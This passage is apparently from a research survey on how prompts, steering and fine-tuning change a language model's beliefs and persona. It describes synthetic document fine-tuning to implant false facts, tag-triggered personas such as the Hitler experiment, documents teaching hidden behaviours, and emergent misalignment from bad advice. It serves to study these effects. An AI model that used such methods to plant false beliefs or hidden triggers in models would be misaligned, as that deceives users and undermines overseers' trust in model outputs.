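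In the first context, a game, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gave two wrong answers, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, the margin for other science questions turned negative. The direction probably tracked which answer the situation called for, rather than a change in what Gemma took to be true about physics. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same confusion in most of the probes they tested.

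Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelled by the real facts. This is a better control than training a separate probe for each instruction, as Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) did in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. When they told Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements incorrectly, its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, but probes could still predict its answers from the middle layers. They suggest that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer late. However, they trained their probes to predict the answer the model had been told to give, so the probes would have worked equally well if the truth direction itself had flipped.

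With the improved probe, Lampinen and colleagues turned to two conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither of them. The team simply placed the scripts in its context as if it had. In both cases the margin stayed roughly stable for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic. Gemma's own answers moved in the same direction:

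| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearer of the two, because what counts as the factual answer about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. In the second row, a conversation in which the model becomes a god also made it worse at questions such as whether it is a large language model. The change reached some related claims but left general science almost intact, roughly as one would expect if the model's belief about the topic had really changed.

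Gemma's representations changed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. A story about a civilization inside the sun changed almost nothing, and a story in which a language model with Gemma's name becomes conscious changed somewhat more. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma behaved like the larger one, but the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it generally uses context less.

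### A changed belief or a changed character

Lampinen and colleagues think that Gemma is playing a role. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The truth readings reverse each time the model switches sides. If those readings reflect the model's own belief rather than the character's, the model holds that belief only weakly.

The opposite-day control does not show whether the direction represents the model's belief or that of the character it is playing. The control rules out a direction that only follows the expected answer. But a direction that tracks what the current speaker sincerely believes would pass it, because someone playing opposite day still thinks the sun is larger than the Earth. That direction would then flip in the chakras conversation, where the speaker apparently means what it says.

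A final turn added to the chakras conversation gives some idea of how robust the change is. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to point out anything problematic in its answers, and the scripted reply criticizes those answers. This moved the margin for chakra questions considerably closer to the facts, but it stayed negative. Oddly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, though Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly.

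The study covers only a few conversations. Its probes also read activations after the answer is in the text, so they cannot show that those activations cause Gemma's answer. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### What steering can show about belief

A common recipe for steering begins with two contrasting sets of prompts, for instance harmful and harmless requests. The researcher records the activations at the last token of each prompt at a chosen layer, averages them within each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction d. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activations h at that layer with

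h′ = h + m · d,

where m sets the strength of the push, and a negative m pushes the other way.

Suppose we steer a model by adding m times w, the weights of a truth probe, to the activations h. The probe's score then rises from w · h + b to w · h + b + m‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. The score would rise even if no later layer used the direction, so a higher reading at the steered layer is not evidence of a changed belief. That evidence has to come from later effects, such as the model's answers or how it treats other statements.

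Pushing a model's activations along a learned direction can change its answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a direction learned from 200 questions and tested on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction and one at right angles to the learned direction each changed them by less than one point. The learned direction therefore has a specific causal effect, but a push could have that effect by making certain answers more likely without changing what the model takes to be true.

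*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. Across three models and four families of tasks, the most effective directions came from activations recorded when a model was about to produce the target behaviour. It was not enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the text the model had read. Directions found this way may mostly represent what the model will do next.

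*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) offers a way to tell whether an edit to a model's activations changes the state it computes from or only pushes it towards a particular output. The researchers trained models to write down a state as it changes step by step under a known rule. They then altered the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the visible text. In an invented example, the text shows 4, the altered activations represent 6, and the next instruction is to add 3. A model that computes from the altered state writes 9. If the instruction is to double the number instead, it writes 12, whereas a model merely pushed towards "9" would write 9 both times. The trained models followed the altered state, but the researchers warn against assuming that every successful edit works this way.

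Schouten and colleagues' experiment with premises comes closest to this test for truth, because they altered one statement and looked for the consequences in another. The effect was real but modest, and they measured it with a probe instead of through the model's answers.

The effect of steering along a direction in one context can also be a poor guide to its effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations, just before its answer, that predicted whether the answer should be yes or no. With no preceding conversation, steering along it made Gemma more inclined to say yes to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more inclined to say no. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. This direction was different from the one in the probing experiments and was read at a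 different token, so the result does not show that the truth direction's effects also reverse.

### A single scale for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples and steering change the same underlying belief in different ways. Their account uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let c be a concept such as "the speaker is a psychopath", c′ its opposite and x the text of the prompt. Then

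log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior, meaning how likely the concept was before any evidence, and the second is the evidence in the text. Examples add evidence. Since earlier work had found that later examples count for less than early ones, the team lets the evidence from N examples grow as γN^(1−α), with γ and α fitted to the data. Steering changes the prior. If the log-odds of a concept depend linearly on the activations, as they do in a logistic probe, then adding m · d raises them by a fixed amount a · m whatever the text says. With b for the prior log-odds, the whole model is

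log-odds of c = a · m + b + γN^(1−α).

It predicts an S-shaped rise in the probability of c as examples accumulate, and another as steering gets stronger. Because the two effects add up, steering should also change how many examples it takes to reach a probability of 50%:

N* = [−(a · m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that b is −6, γ is 2 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the probability reaches 50% after nine examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces the number needed to four, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to sixteen. With no examples in the prompt, adding 2 raises the probability only from about 0.2% to 1.8%. With four examples, the same steering raises it from 12% to 50%. An intervention can therefore seem ineffective in one prompt and powerful in another, even though it changes the log-odds by the same amount in both.

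To test this, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples answered as one of five personas would answer them, including a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who thinks life has no meaning. They then asked the model whether various statements were something it would say. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the observed ones for steering strengths left out of the fitting. Other models gave similar results, and Llama 3.1 70B needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona.

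The fit breaks down under strong steering, when the answers drift towards an even split between yes and no. Steering also worked at only one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini. More seriously, the team equates the model's belief in a persona with the probability that it gives that persona's answer, so the equation could describe either a model that has adopted a psychopath's outlook or one that has worked out which answers the prompt calls for. This belief is also about who is speaking, not about facts such as whether light needs an aether. Finally, the term a · m has the same sign in every context, so the equation as it stands cannot produce the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw after the chakras conversation.

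### Whole personas from harmless facts

If examples are evidence about who is speaking, a few biographical details might bring out opinions that the details never mention. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled prompts with individually harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked, without giving his name. After about six examples, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time, and the share rose along the S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts.

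The model's answers to unrelated questions changed too. On five questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge's rating of how well its answers fitted an aligned assistant fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a wider set of 38 questions, the rating fell from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time but gave better-behaved answers than Llama did, so a model can evidently adopt a character's name without adopting as much of the character's outlook.

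The team also tied the persona to a formatting tag by mixing tagged facts about Hitler with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time, while its replies to untagged questions were closer to the assistant's. When the team moved the tags to the assistant's answers, the pattern reversed.

Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names in the prompt produced essentially no shift, although these datasets came from earlier fine-tuning work on the same kind of generalization. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can only call up a persona the model already knows well from pretraining, and a list of dishes doesn't point to any particular persona.

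One reader who tried a similar experiment, with all the facts in a single user message, got replies that discussed "the individual in question" as someone else. The team had seen the same thing and agreed that personas induced by examples are "largely role-play". The persona's spread to new topics is therefore weak evidence of belief, since a model can extend a role well beyond the examples. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found that biographical examples also shift the readings of truth probes, so the change is not confined to the replies.

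### Whether a temporary change must be shallow

All these effects disappear when the context or the steering does, and it is tempting to conclude that they only affect the surface. A mathematical result shows why that doesn't follow. Let z be the list of numbers that reaches a table of weights W when the model reads a token without some earlier context, and z_C the list that reaches it with that context. Now change the weights by

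ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖².

Multiplying the new table of weights by z gives Wz + W(z_C − z), which equals Wz_C, so the new weights produce exactly the same output without the context as the original weights do with it. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved this for simplified models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to current designs, with a further adjustment for the residual stream, and used it to reproduce the output of small Gemma 3 models almost exactly.

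The change ΔW has rank 1, so it resembles a low-rank adapter, except that it has to be recalculated for every token. The equivalence holds for any context, including an instruction to pretend, so it cannot show that a context changes beliefs. It does show that, during a given computation, a context can do anything that some change to the weights would do.

A model may encode something from its context and fail to use it, so the depth of a temporary change still needs testing. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk between neighbouring words. The models' activations came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The models reliably chose a neighbouring word when they continued the walk directly, but often failed when the walk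 was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a reply. Their activations encoded the grid just as well in both cases.

In a harder task, models had to work out a rule such as "move two steps down" from examples and apply it to a new word. The open models, including the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used, reached at most about 40% on the smaller grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a model encodes it but does not use it. Conversations usually state their claims in plain words, which is closer to being given the coordinates, and Gemma's answers about chakras did change along with its probe readings. But nobody has shown that Gemma would use those claims in unrelated tasks, as a model with a real belief should.

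How the context presents a claim also affects whether a model acts as if the claim is true. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* uses documents saying that Qwen3 believes some claim even though it is false. With these documents in its prompt, the model acted as if Qwen3 held the belief, but not as if the claim were true. After training on them, it did act as if the claim were true when a system prompt identified it as Qwen3.

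Context can also counteract training. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler and then filled its prompt with an ordinary assistant's answers. After two passes through the training data, these answers restored 68% of the alignment the model had lost, but after five passes they restored only 14%. In terms of Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the extra training appears to have raised the persona's prior log-odds, so the same answers no longer provided enough evidence against it.

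## Implanting a single false fact by training

Training can put a claim into a model's weights, but early experiments suggested that plain statements in training data had little effect. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations in which an assistant refused all questions about injured or infected body parts. They added statements, phrased 200 ways, that the assistant should answer questions about a few body parts missing from those conversations. The statements multiplied the odds of a helpful reply by about 1.8, which would turn a 1% chance into about 1.8%. In a second task, the effect grew little with model size, up to 175 billion weights.

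Those statements competed with examples of the opposite behaviour and all said much the same thing. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) uses far more text, and the text is far more varied.

### Forty thousand documents from one claim

Slocum and colleagues start from their description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim about traders and Fibonacci ratios, the description includes an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that supposedly explain the effect and a hedge fund that profited from it. A language model lists kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, and criticizes and revises every draft. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second did not help.

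This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, for about $80 per fact. The team mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starts each invented document with a short tag that the model is not trained to write. The model learns to write about the fact after seeing the tag, so it is less likely to bring it up in normal conversation, where the tag is absent.

The team then trains a rank-64 adapter on the mixture in a single pass. A rank-1 adapter did much worse after one pass but produced strong belief after ten. A rank-1 adapter has only about 16,000 numbers for a table of 67 million weights, so implanting a belief doesn't require a large change to the model.

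### How SDF compares with prompting and model editing

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared synthetic document finetuning (SDF) with two methods that need less compute. The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits a model by directly calculating a change to its weights.

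AlphaEdit treats a table of weights as a store of keys and values. The activations at the last token of a subject, such as "cake baking", serve as the key, and the edit changes the table so that this key leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". This method suits facts that fit into a short sentence. The team had to break each invented world into many such sentences, and no sentence length worked well. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context changes the activations at the subject's last token, so the edit attaches the new value to the whole longer phrase. Many more rewordings of each sentence did not reliably help.

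SDF and prompting both did well on the tests of generality for all but the egregious facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. SDF models used their implanted facts in programming tasks, although their training documents looked nothing like those tasks. A model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity even changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all their training documents were in English.

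When the team challenged the models, SDF models kept their implanted beliefs more often than prompted models did. A system prompt telling a model to distrust its training lowered an SDF model's belief only slightly. Prompted models gave up their claims much more often, both after this instruction and in debates with Claude. SDF models often argued back, citing details from their invented worlds. Egregious facts were again the exception.

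This comparison somewhat favours SDF, because a prompted model has the source of the claim in its context and can easily set the claim aside. But that is also a real difference between the methods. Prompting remained less effective than SDF even when the prompt included the whole invented world or 20 example exchanges. Giving an SDF model the persuasive prompt did not reliably strengthen its belief, and considerably weakened its belief in egregious facts.

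Standard truth probes distinguished the two methods much less well than the behavioural tests did. After either method, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, unless the false claim was egregious. Since instructions can change a probe's output, the behavioural tests are better evidence of the difference.

The adversarial probes detected most of the implanted facts, but missed all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Those three are the more impressive result, because the model's training data presumably included reports that contradicted them. The test covered only the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so results might differ for the 70B model. Removing the implanted true facts from the probe's training data made the false claims about events before the cutoff easier to detect, presumably because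 the probe could then rely on traces of the synthetic documents.

### Whether more reasoning undoes the belief

A model that thinks for longer has more chances to notice that an implanted fact conflicts with the rest of what it knows. To test whether this happens, Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering. They lengthened the reasoning by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anywhere from five seconds to a full working day, or forcing an exact number of reasoning tokens. In every case they also told it to look for contradictions.

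None of this consistently reduced belief. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false fact was egregious and towards the falsehood if it was more plausible. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The longest reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. A model trained to question its own knowledge might do better with longer reasoning, but Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they know.

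### What makes an implanted fact go deep

How plausible a claim is to the original model explains much of why some facts are easier to implant than others. To find out which features of the training documents matter, the team started with a poor set, which had vague references to the claim, contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the invented world and making them state the claim more directly both helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less.

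The apparent authority of the sources also made little difference, with belief about the same whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

The team varied how many different prompts had produced the training documents while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on downstream tasks and other indirect tests. Repetition is apparently enough to teach a model to assert a claim, but using the claim elsewhere seems to depend on training with documents that present it in many settings.

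Belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents. Adding more mainly helped with egregious facts and with the test in which a model compares the false world and the real one. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set several times worked almost as well as using more documents. For one egregious fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

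Across open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, belief in the false fact stayed level or rose with size. The team could not train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so it used invented conversations instead. The largest of these models showed some of the strongest belief.

### Documents that announce they are false

If realism matters so little, a model might learn a claim even from a document labeled false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. It evidently did not apply that ability during training, or applied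 it and learned the claims anyway.

Teaching a model about SDF beforehand did not weaken the implanted beliefs either. The team first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the method, then implanted false facts as usual. The model believed them as strongly as models without the extra training did.

Slocum and colleagues prevented the model from believing the false facts by training it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the facts were true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered truthfully. Putting the same instruction at the top of plain documents did not fully prevent belief. They suggest that the instruction leads the model to attribute the falsehoods to a role, so training changes that role rather than the model's usual character.

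Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, ran similar tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Two of the false claims came from earlier work by Harry Mayne and colleagues, who call the failure to learn such warnings "Negation Neglect". One was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other was about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman added 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented people and things. The tests measured how often the trained model treated the content as false.

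| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with no label | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as untrue at both ends | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unlabelled documents with edited gradients | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

With emphatic labels stating that no part of the text described real events, the model recognized the falsehoods about 9% of the time on average, no better than without the labels. The Sheeran result is more pessimistic than Slocum and colleagues' finding that labels weaken belief in egregious facts, perhaps because Penman's model was much smaller. The model had no earlier knowledge about the novelists that could contradict the documents, so the label was its only reason to doubt them.

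The last row describes Penman's remedy. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to make the document's text more probable. Penman trained a set of small networks to add corrections to the gradients, so that a model trained on the unlabelled documents would answer as the same model did when a prompt explained that the documents were fiction. Penman then used the networks on new documents without training them further.

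The result is an ordinary adapter, with no extra parts when the model runs. A model's weights can therefore hold both a claim and the information that it is fiction, though ordinary training on labelled documents rarely achieves this. Penman suggests this may be because the label makes up so few of the tokens. In another version, the networks taught the model that the AI safety organization Redwood Research had planted the claims as a test. The model mentioned this mostly when a question was about whether the content was real, and never in answers to neutral questions. This is closer to using information about a claim's source than to repeating a stock warning.

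Ordinary training on a denied claim does not always make a model treat the claim as true. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, training on documents about Qwen3's false beliefs made the model act on those claims only when its prompt identified it as Qwen3. This result may differ from Penman's because those documents did not otherwise assert the claims, whereas Penman's labels surrounded long texts that did.

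### Facts a model knows but does not use

Researchers who use SDF to prepare models for alignment tests often find that a model can recall an implanted fact when asked but ignores it during a task. For example, it might answer that European regulators prefer defensive programming, then rewrite software without taking this into account.

They have had some success by leaving out the tag and the web pages that Slocum and colleagues use to keep a fact from coming up too often. Documents closer to the test also helped, such as ones about how those regulators want programmers to rewrite that kind of software. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the documents worked best, but it made some models write like web pages and damaged their ability to hold a conversation.

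These remedies make the behaviour weaker evidence of a deep belief. A model that uses a fact only after training on documents about almost the same task has shown little ability to generalize, and a model that brings the fact up everywhere may use it simply because it is prominent.

### One model for any false fact

SDF requires a new training run for every set of facts, which makes it slow to test a model under many beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. They used language models to generate roughly 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, from astronomy to weather, and several hundred documents about each fact. During training, they put a prompt before each document with the relevant fact between special tags, and the model learned to predict only the document. To test the model, they put a new fact between the tags and asked questions in the usual way.

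Training only on these documents made the model accept false claims even without the tags. The researchers therefore added documents about true facts, along with ordinary questions that had no tags, empty tags or irrelevant tags.

Qwen3-8B's belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. This rate excludes responses that name the prompt as the source. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points. Adding more documents about the same facts helped less. With 40 training facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

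The training facts and the new ones came from the same process, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after training on 4,000.

The belief was weaker under challenge. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by ordinary SDF on the one fact held to it more often, both in this test and on questions that took the real fact for granted.

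In many of the remaining failures, the model used the fact but mentioned the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger removed these with reinforcement learning that rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures. Before this training, a model's failure to mention the prompt was evidence that it treated the fact as its own knowledge, because the original model nearly always named the prompt when it went along with a tagged fact. After the training, a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge earns the same reward as one that has learned not to mention the source, and the belief rate cannot be used to distinguish them.

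In one failed run with too high a learning rate, the model almost stopped writing reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. Writing less reasoning gave it fewer places to mention the prompt, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it believed the implanted fact.

Measures that were not part of the reward are more useful. Reinforcement learning modestly raised the share of challenging conversations in which the model stood by the false fact, from 47% to 55%. When the researchers refitted the Jacobian lens on the trained model, they still found almost no falsity words for false facts between the tags, which addresses the concern that training had made the original lens unreliable. The rewarded model more readily abandoned the facts with more falsity words, which suggests that the lens detects something relevant to belief.

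The method looks less promising for larger models. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on tagged facts about 90% of the time, but mostly by openly following the tag. It acted on them without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

### Damage to other beliefs

Training on confident documents about things that do not exist can make a model more likely to take other invented things to be real. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained by ordinary SDF on one false fact, whether invented things such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River were real or fictional. The models gave "real" an average probability of 34%, up from 0.8% in the original model. The figure was 12% for the single model trained on many tagged facts. Confidence in real things stayed at about 95%.

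Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this "reality drift" in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They found more of it in models trained on documents about a hidden behaviour, such as promoting animal welfare without being asked. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. These documents lacked the tag that Slocum and colleagues use. Adding it reduced the average probability for made-up entities from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach.

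In truth probes of the model's activations, the average probability for made-up entities rose only from 45% to 50%, while for real ones it fell from 76% to 60%. This suggests that the model distinguishes less sharply between real and unreal things in general, although its answers suggest that it has become credulous.

Implanting a false fact can also affect a model's ordinary beliefs. In one set of experiments with small Llama 3 models, training a 3-billion-parameter model on a false fact about cakes raised the probability that a probe assigned to related claims by 27 percentage points, but it also shifted some unrelated beliefs. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the related claims hardly changed. Training on any of three egregiously false claims also made it harder for a probe to distinguish simple true statements from false ones, even after the probe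 was refitted. Training on ordinary conversations had no such effect, but training on mathematical reasoning did, so falsehood may not be the only cause.

### Training the belief in at an earlier stage

Nutter and colleagues suspect that much of this damage comes from applying SDF to a finished assistant, where it interferes with what the later stages of training taught. Developers could instead add the documents during midtraining, after the main pretraining and before the model becomes an assistant. But they would then have to repeat the assistant training for every new set of documents.

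The team's alternative, grafting, reuses the assistant training that already exists. They train an adapter on the pretrained model and add the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

θ_graft = θ_assistant + Δ, where Δ = θ_pretrained+documents − θ_pretrained.

Suppose one weight is 2.0 in the pretrained model and 1.5 in the assistant. If training on the documents moves the pretrained weight to 2.3, then Δ is 0.3 and the grafted weight is 1.8. The calculation assumes that the changes from the two kinds of training can be added together, so it only approximates doing one after the other.

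To test it on false facts, the team implanted five claims in Qwen3-14B. They also measured how consistent the model's preferences were by having it choose between two items at a time from a list of 500. A decisiveness score of 0 means its choices were no more predictable than coin flips, and 100 means they were completely predictable.

| Model | Belief in the false facts | Decisiveness | Gap between real and made-up entities | General abilities |
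|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.8 | 65.3 | 87.3 | 78.9 |
| SDF on the assistant | 92.8 | 30.6 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 33.1 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 60.1 | 80.5 | 78.1 |

The graft implanted the claims slightly less strongly than ordinary SDF did, and weaker training might do less damage. For the third row, the team therefore stopped ordinary SDF at about the same level of belief as the graft. The resulting model was still much worse than the graft on the other three measures.

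The team also ran the full midtraining procedure once, on documents about animal welfare, with a shorter version of assistant training. Grafting was a less convincing substitute here. The fully midtrained model was only 5 percentage points more likely to call made-up entities real than a comparison model without the documents. The grafted model gave these entities a 50% chance of being real, compared with 61% for the model with ordinary SDF, so grafting avoided only about a third of the drift. It did prevent a collapse in school mathematics. The grafted model got 65% of answers correct, compared with 3% for the model with ordinary SDF and 82% for the comparison model.

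Nutter and colleagues tested whether any earlier checkpoint would work by training adapters at several stages of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Only the adapter trained before any assistant training preserved both the gap between real and made-up entities and the model's decisiveness. An adapter from the first stage of assistant training did about as much damage as one from the finished model. The early adapter worked on every later version, but in the finished assistant it produced the trained behaviour less strongly than ordinary SDF did, scoring 42 out of 100 compared with 57.

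An adapter can also fail to transfer if it was trained at too early a stage. *Graft organisms*, a collection of adapters from related experiments, includes some trained on OLMo 3 7B at the end of its first pretraining stage, before midtraining. These had almost no effect on the finished chat model, while adapters from the first stage of assistant training worked as well as training the chat model directly. Each adapter comes from a single training run, so the result is preliminary. It suggests that the change in weights carries over only if the two versions of the model are similar enough, and that the best time to train an adapter for grafting may be a fairly narrow window between midtraining and assistant training.

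## Training a character compared with training on harmful advice

Synthetic documents usually implant one claim at a time, whereas a person's outlook involves thousands of beliefs. A model that really took on Darwin's outlook would have to accept the aether and doubt that continents move, even if neither came up during its training. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether giving a model a character changes its beliefs this broadly. They compared four ways of giving a model a character with training on harmful advice, which doesn't describe a character.

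Sturgeon and colleagues explain that they used people from history because nobody really knows what a fictional character such as Voldemort believes. Historians know fairly well what an educated naturalist believed in 1882, and the model can reliably identify which of those beliefs later proved false.

### Fifteen characters and five interventions

Ten of the 15 characters are real people: Darwin, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie, Nikola Tesla, Alan Turing, Richard Nixon, Machiavelli, Herodotus, Thucydides and the medieval scientist Ibn al-Haytham. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer, who have the outlook of their period but no famous biography. The main statements for each character fall into four groups of 120, shown here with examples for Darwin.

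| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light waves | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

The lightest intervention was a system prompt that gave the character's name, place, year, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. In-context learning (ICL) instead used up to 32 biographical questions and answers. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Claude answered the same 300 questions in the role of each character, and the model trained on the answers three times. The published examples are personal, such as which smell reminds Darwin of a particular place, so this training may have contained little of his science.

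The heaviest of the four methods comes from *Open Character Training* (2025), which describes a way to give a model a character in three stages, and tests it on three small models with 11 characters. First, the developers write a constitution, a short description of the character's voice and outlook. Next comes direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question. In Sturgeon and colleagues' version, another model, DeepSeek V4, writes the preferred answer with the constitution in front of it, and the model's own out-of-character reply is the rejected one. The loss for each pair is

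loss = −log σ(β · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]), where r(y) = log(p(y) / p₀(y)).

Here p(y) is the model's current probability of giving answer y, p₀(y) is that probability before training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the character's answer gains probability relative to the ordinary assistant's, so the method trains the model away from its usual replies as well as towards new ones. In the last stage, the model trains on descriptions of itself that it wrote as the character. The report calls the pipeline OCT.

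The fifth intervention was fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Researchers had earlier found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment (EM). Sturgeon and colleagues tested a Qwen 2.5 14B model that another team had already trained in this way, and trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B themselves. They asked each model 24 open questions, 50 times each. The share of answers that a judge found coherent but clearly misaligned rose from zero to 12.6% for Qwen 2.5, 10% for Qwen 3 and 6% for Llama.

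Darwin's beliefs make little sense as a test for these models, so the team used 200 pairs of true and false statements in each of 13 categories, including denial of atrocities, conspiracy theories, excuses for shoplifting and the capitals of countries. The team uses the term "historical evil" for the two categories that cover denial of atrocities or praise for the people behind them.

All the character methods got Llama to behave as the character, though ICL did so less reliably. When asked for details such as the character's name, birthplace and period, Llama answered as the character every time with a system prompt, 98% of the time after SFT and 50% of the time with ICL, which used 32 biographical examples. The ICL figure was lower because Llama usually recognized the famous characters but never the obscure ones. A judge also rated how strongly Llama's answers to open questions, such as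 what it would do as ruler of the world, expressed the character. The average rating was 87 out of 100 after SFT, 59 with the system prompt and 30 with ICL. So if SFT fails to change what Llama represents as true, that isn't because Llama failed to learn the character.

### What the probes and the challenges found

The behavioural figures come from the tests with prefilled claims, in which the user either objects or asks a follow-up question.

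| Training | Model | Change on the probe's 0-to-1 scale | Claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a character | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| SFT on a character | Qwen 3 8B | 0.04 | 18% | 28% |
| OCT | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 (a gap, explained below) | 62% | 70% |
| OCT | Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 (a gap) | 42% | 54% |
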